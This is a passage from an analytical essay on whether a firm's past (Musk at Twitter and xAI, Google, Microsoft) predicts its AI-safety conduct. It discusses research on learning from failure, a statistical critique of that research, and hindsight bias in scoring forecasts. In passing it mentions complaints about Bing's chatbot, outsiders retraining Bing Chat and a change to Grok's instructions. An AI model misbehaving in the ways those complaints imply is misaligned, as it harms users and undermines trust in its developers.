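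Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers between companies and found that managers affected how strongly a company was exposed to market-wide risks. The same doubt may apply to this finding because the method is similar. Jarosiewicz and Ross allow that managers may have their own styles, but suggest these may be too complex to find in financial accounts. The evidence for Musk's influence therefore has to come mainly from what happened at Twitter and xAI.

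### Do companies learn from failure?

Imprinting and management style both suggest that a company will repeat its past. But if companies learn from failure, one that has suffered a public disaster should be less likely to suffer another. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested this on organizations that launch rockets and satellites. The industry suits the question because its failures are "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

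The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The researchers inferred these percentages from later launches and did not test anyone's knowledge directly.

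They also found that organizations learn poorly from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little to investigate. The same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia the following year. Microsoft missed a similar warning in the complaints about Bing's chatbot in India.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a serious objection to studies of this kind, including the one on launches. The usual method predicts each result from the number of earlier successes and failures. But the attempts after an organization's second failure, up to and including its third, are by definition a string of successes ending in a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, even if every result is random. The model tends to offset this with an estimate that past failures reduce the risk, which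 looks like learning.

In a simulation of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning, this method still produced strong evidence of learning. Using an improved method, the critics found no direct evidence that people had learned from failed liver transplants. In some versions of the analysis, one failed operation made another more likely. The critics didn't reanalyze the rocket launches, so Madsen and Desai could still be right about them, but their percentages are not a safe basis for a forecast about Google or Microsoft.

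A theory that predicts both repetition and improvement is also risky, because it can fit either outcome. A writer could cite persistent habits when Google left similar errors in AI Overviews, then cite learning when Microsoft prevented strangers from retraining Bing Chat. A useful forecast must specify in advance which faults the company will fix and which it will repeat.

### Famous failures and hindsight

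Four of the eight forecasts were right, three were wrong and one was too vague. The total means little because the forecasts were written after the events, and it depends on which forecasts are included. For example, Google did not respond to the researchers who scored its platforms in 2022, which could have led to a ninth forecast that it would also ignore people who scored its AI disclosures. That forecast would have been wrong, making the total four right and four wrong.

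Whether a forecast comes true also depends on its wording. The forecast about Grok's instructions came true because it referred to "someone at xAI". A forecaster in July 2023 might not have thought of a system prompt at all. If she had, she would more naturally have written that Musk would order the change, and public evidence is not enough to establish whether he did.

One answer to these objections is to use evidence that researchers collected by a fixed rule, whether or not there had been a scandal. Stelling and colleagues assessed all 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, so Google and xAI were not chosen for their famous failures. The 2022 platform ranking predicted the results of that assessment poorly. The successful forecasts came mostly from well-known episodes, as one would expect if fame had influenced which episodes were chosen.

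The episodes still have some value as evidence. A safety framework is a set of promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may overrate companies that promise a lot and don't follow through. A score for written policies can miss conduct, such as the missing model card for Grok 4 and the small size of xAI's safety team. Scores and episodes have different weaknesses, so a forecast is safer if it fits both.

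Hindsight is harder to remove. When Twitter accepted Musk's offer in 2022, Abrougui and colleagues could write only that the effect on the company "is to be determined". A forecaster in July 2023 had a large advantage over them because she could see what Musk had done with the company in his first eight months.
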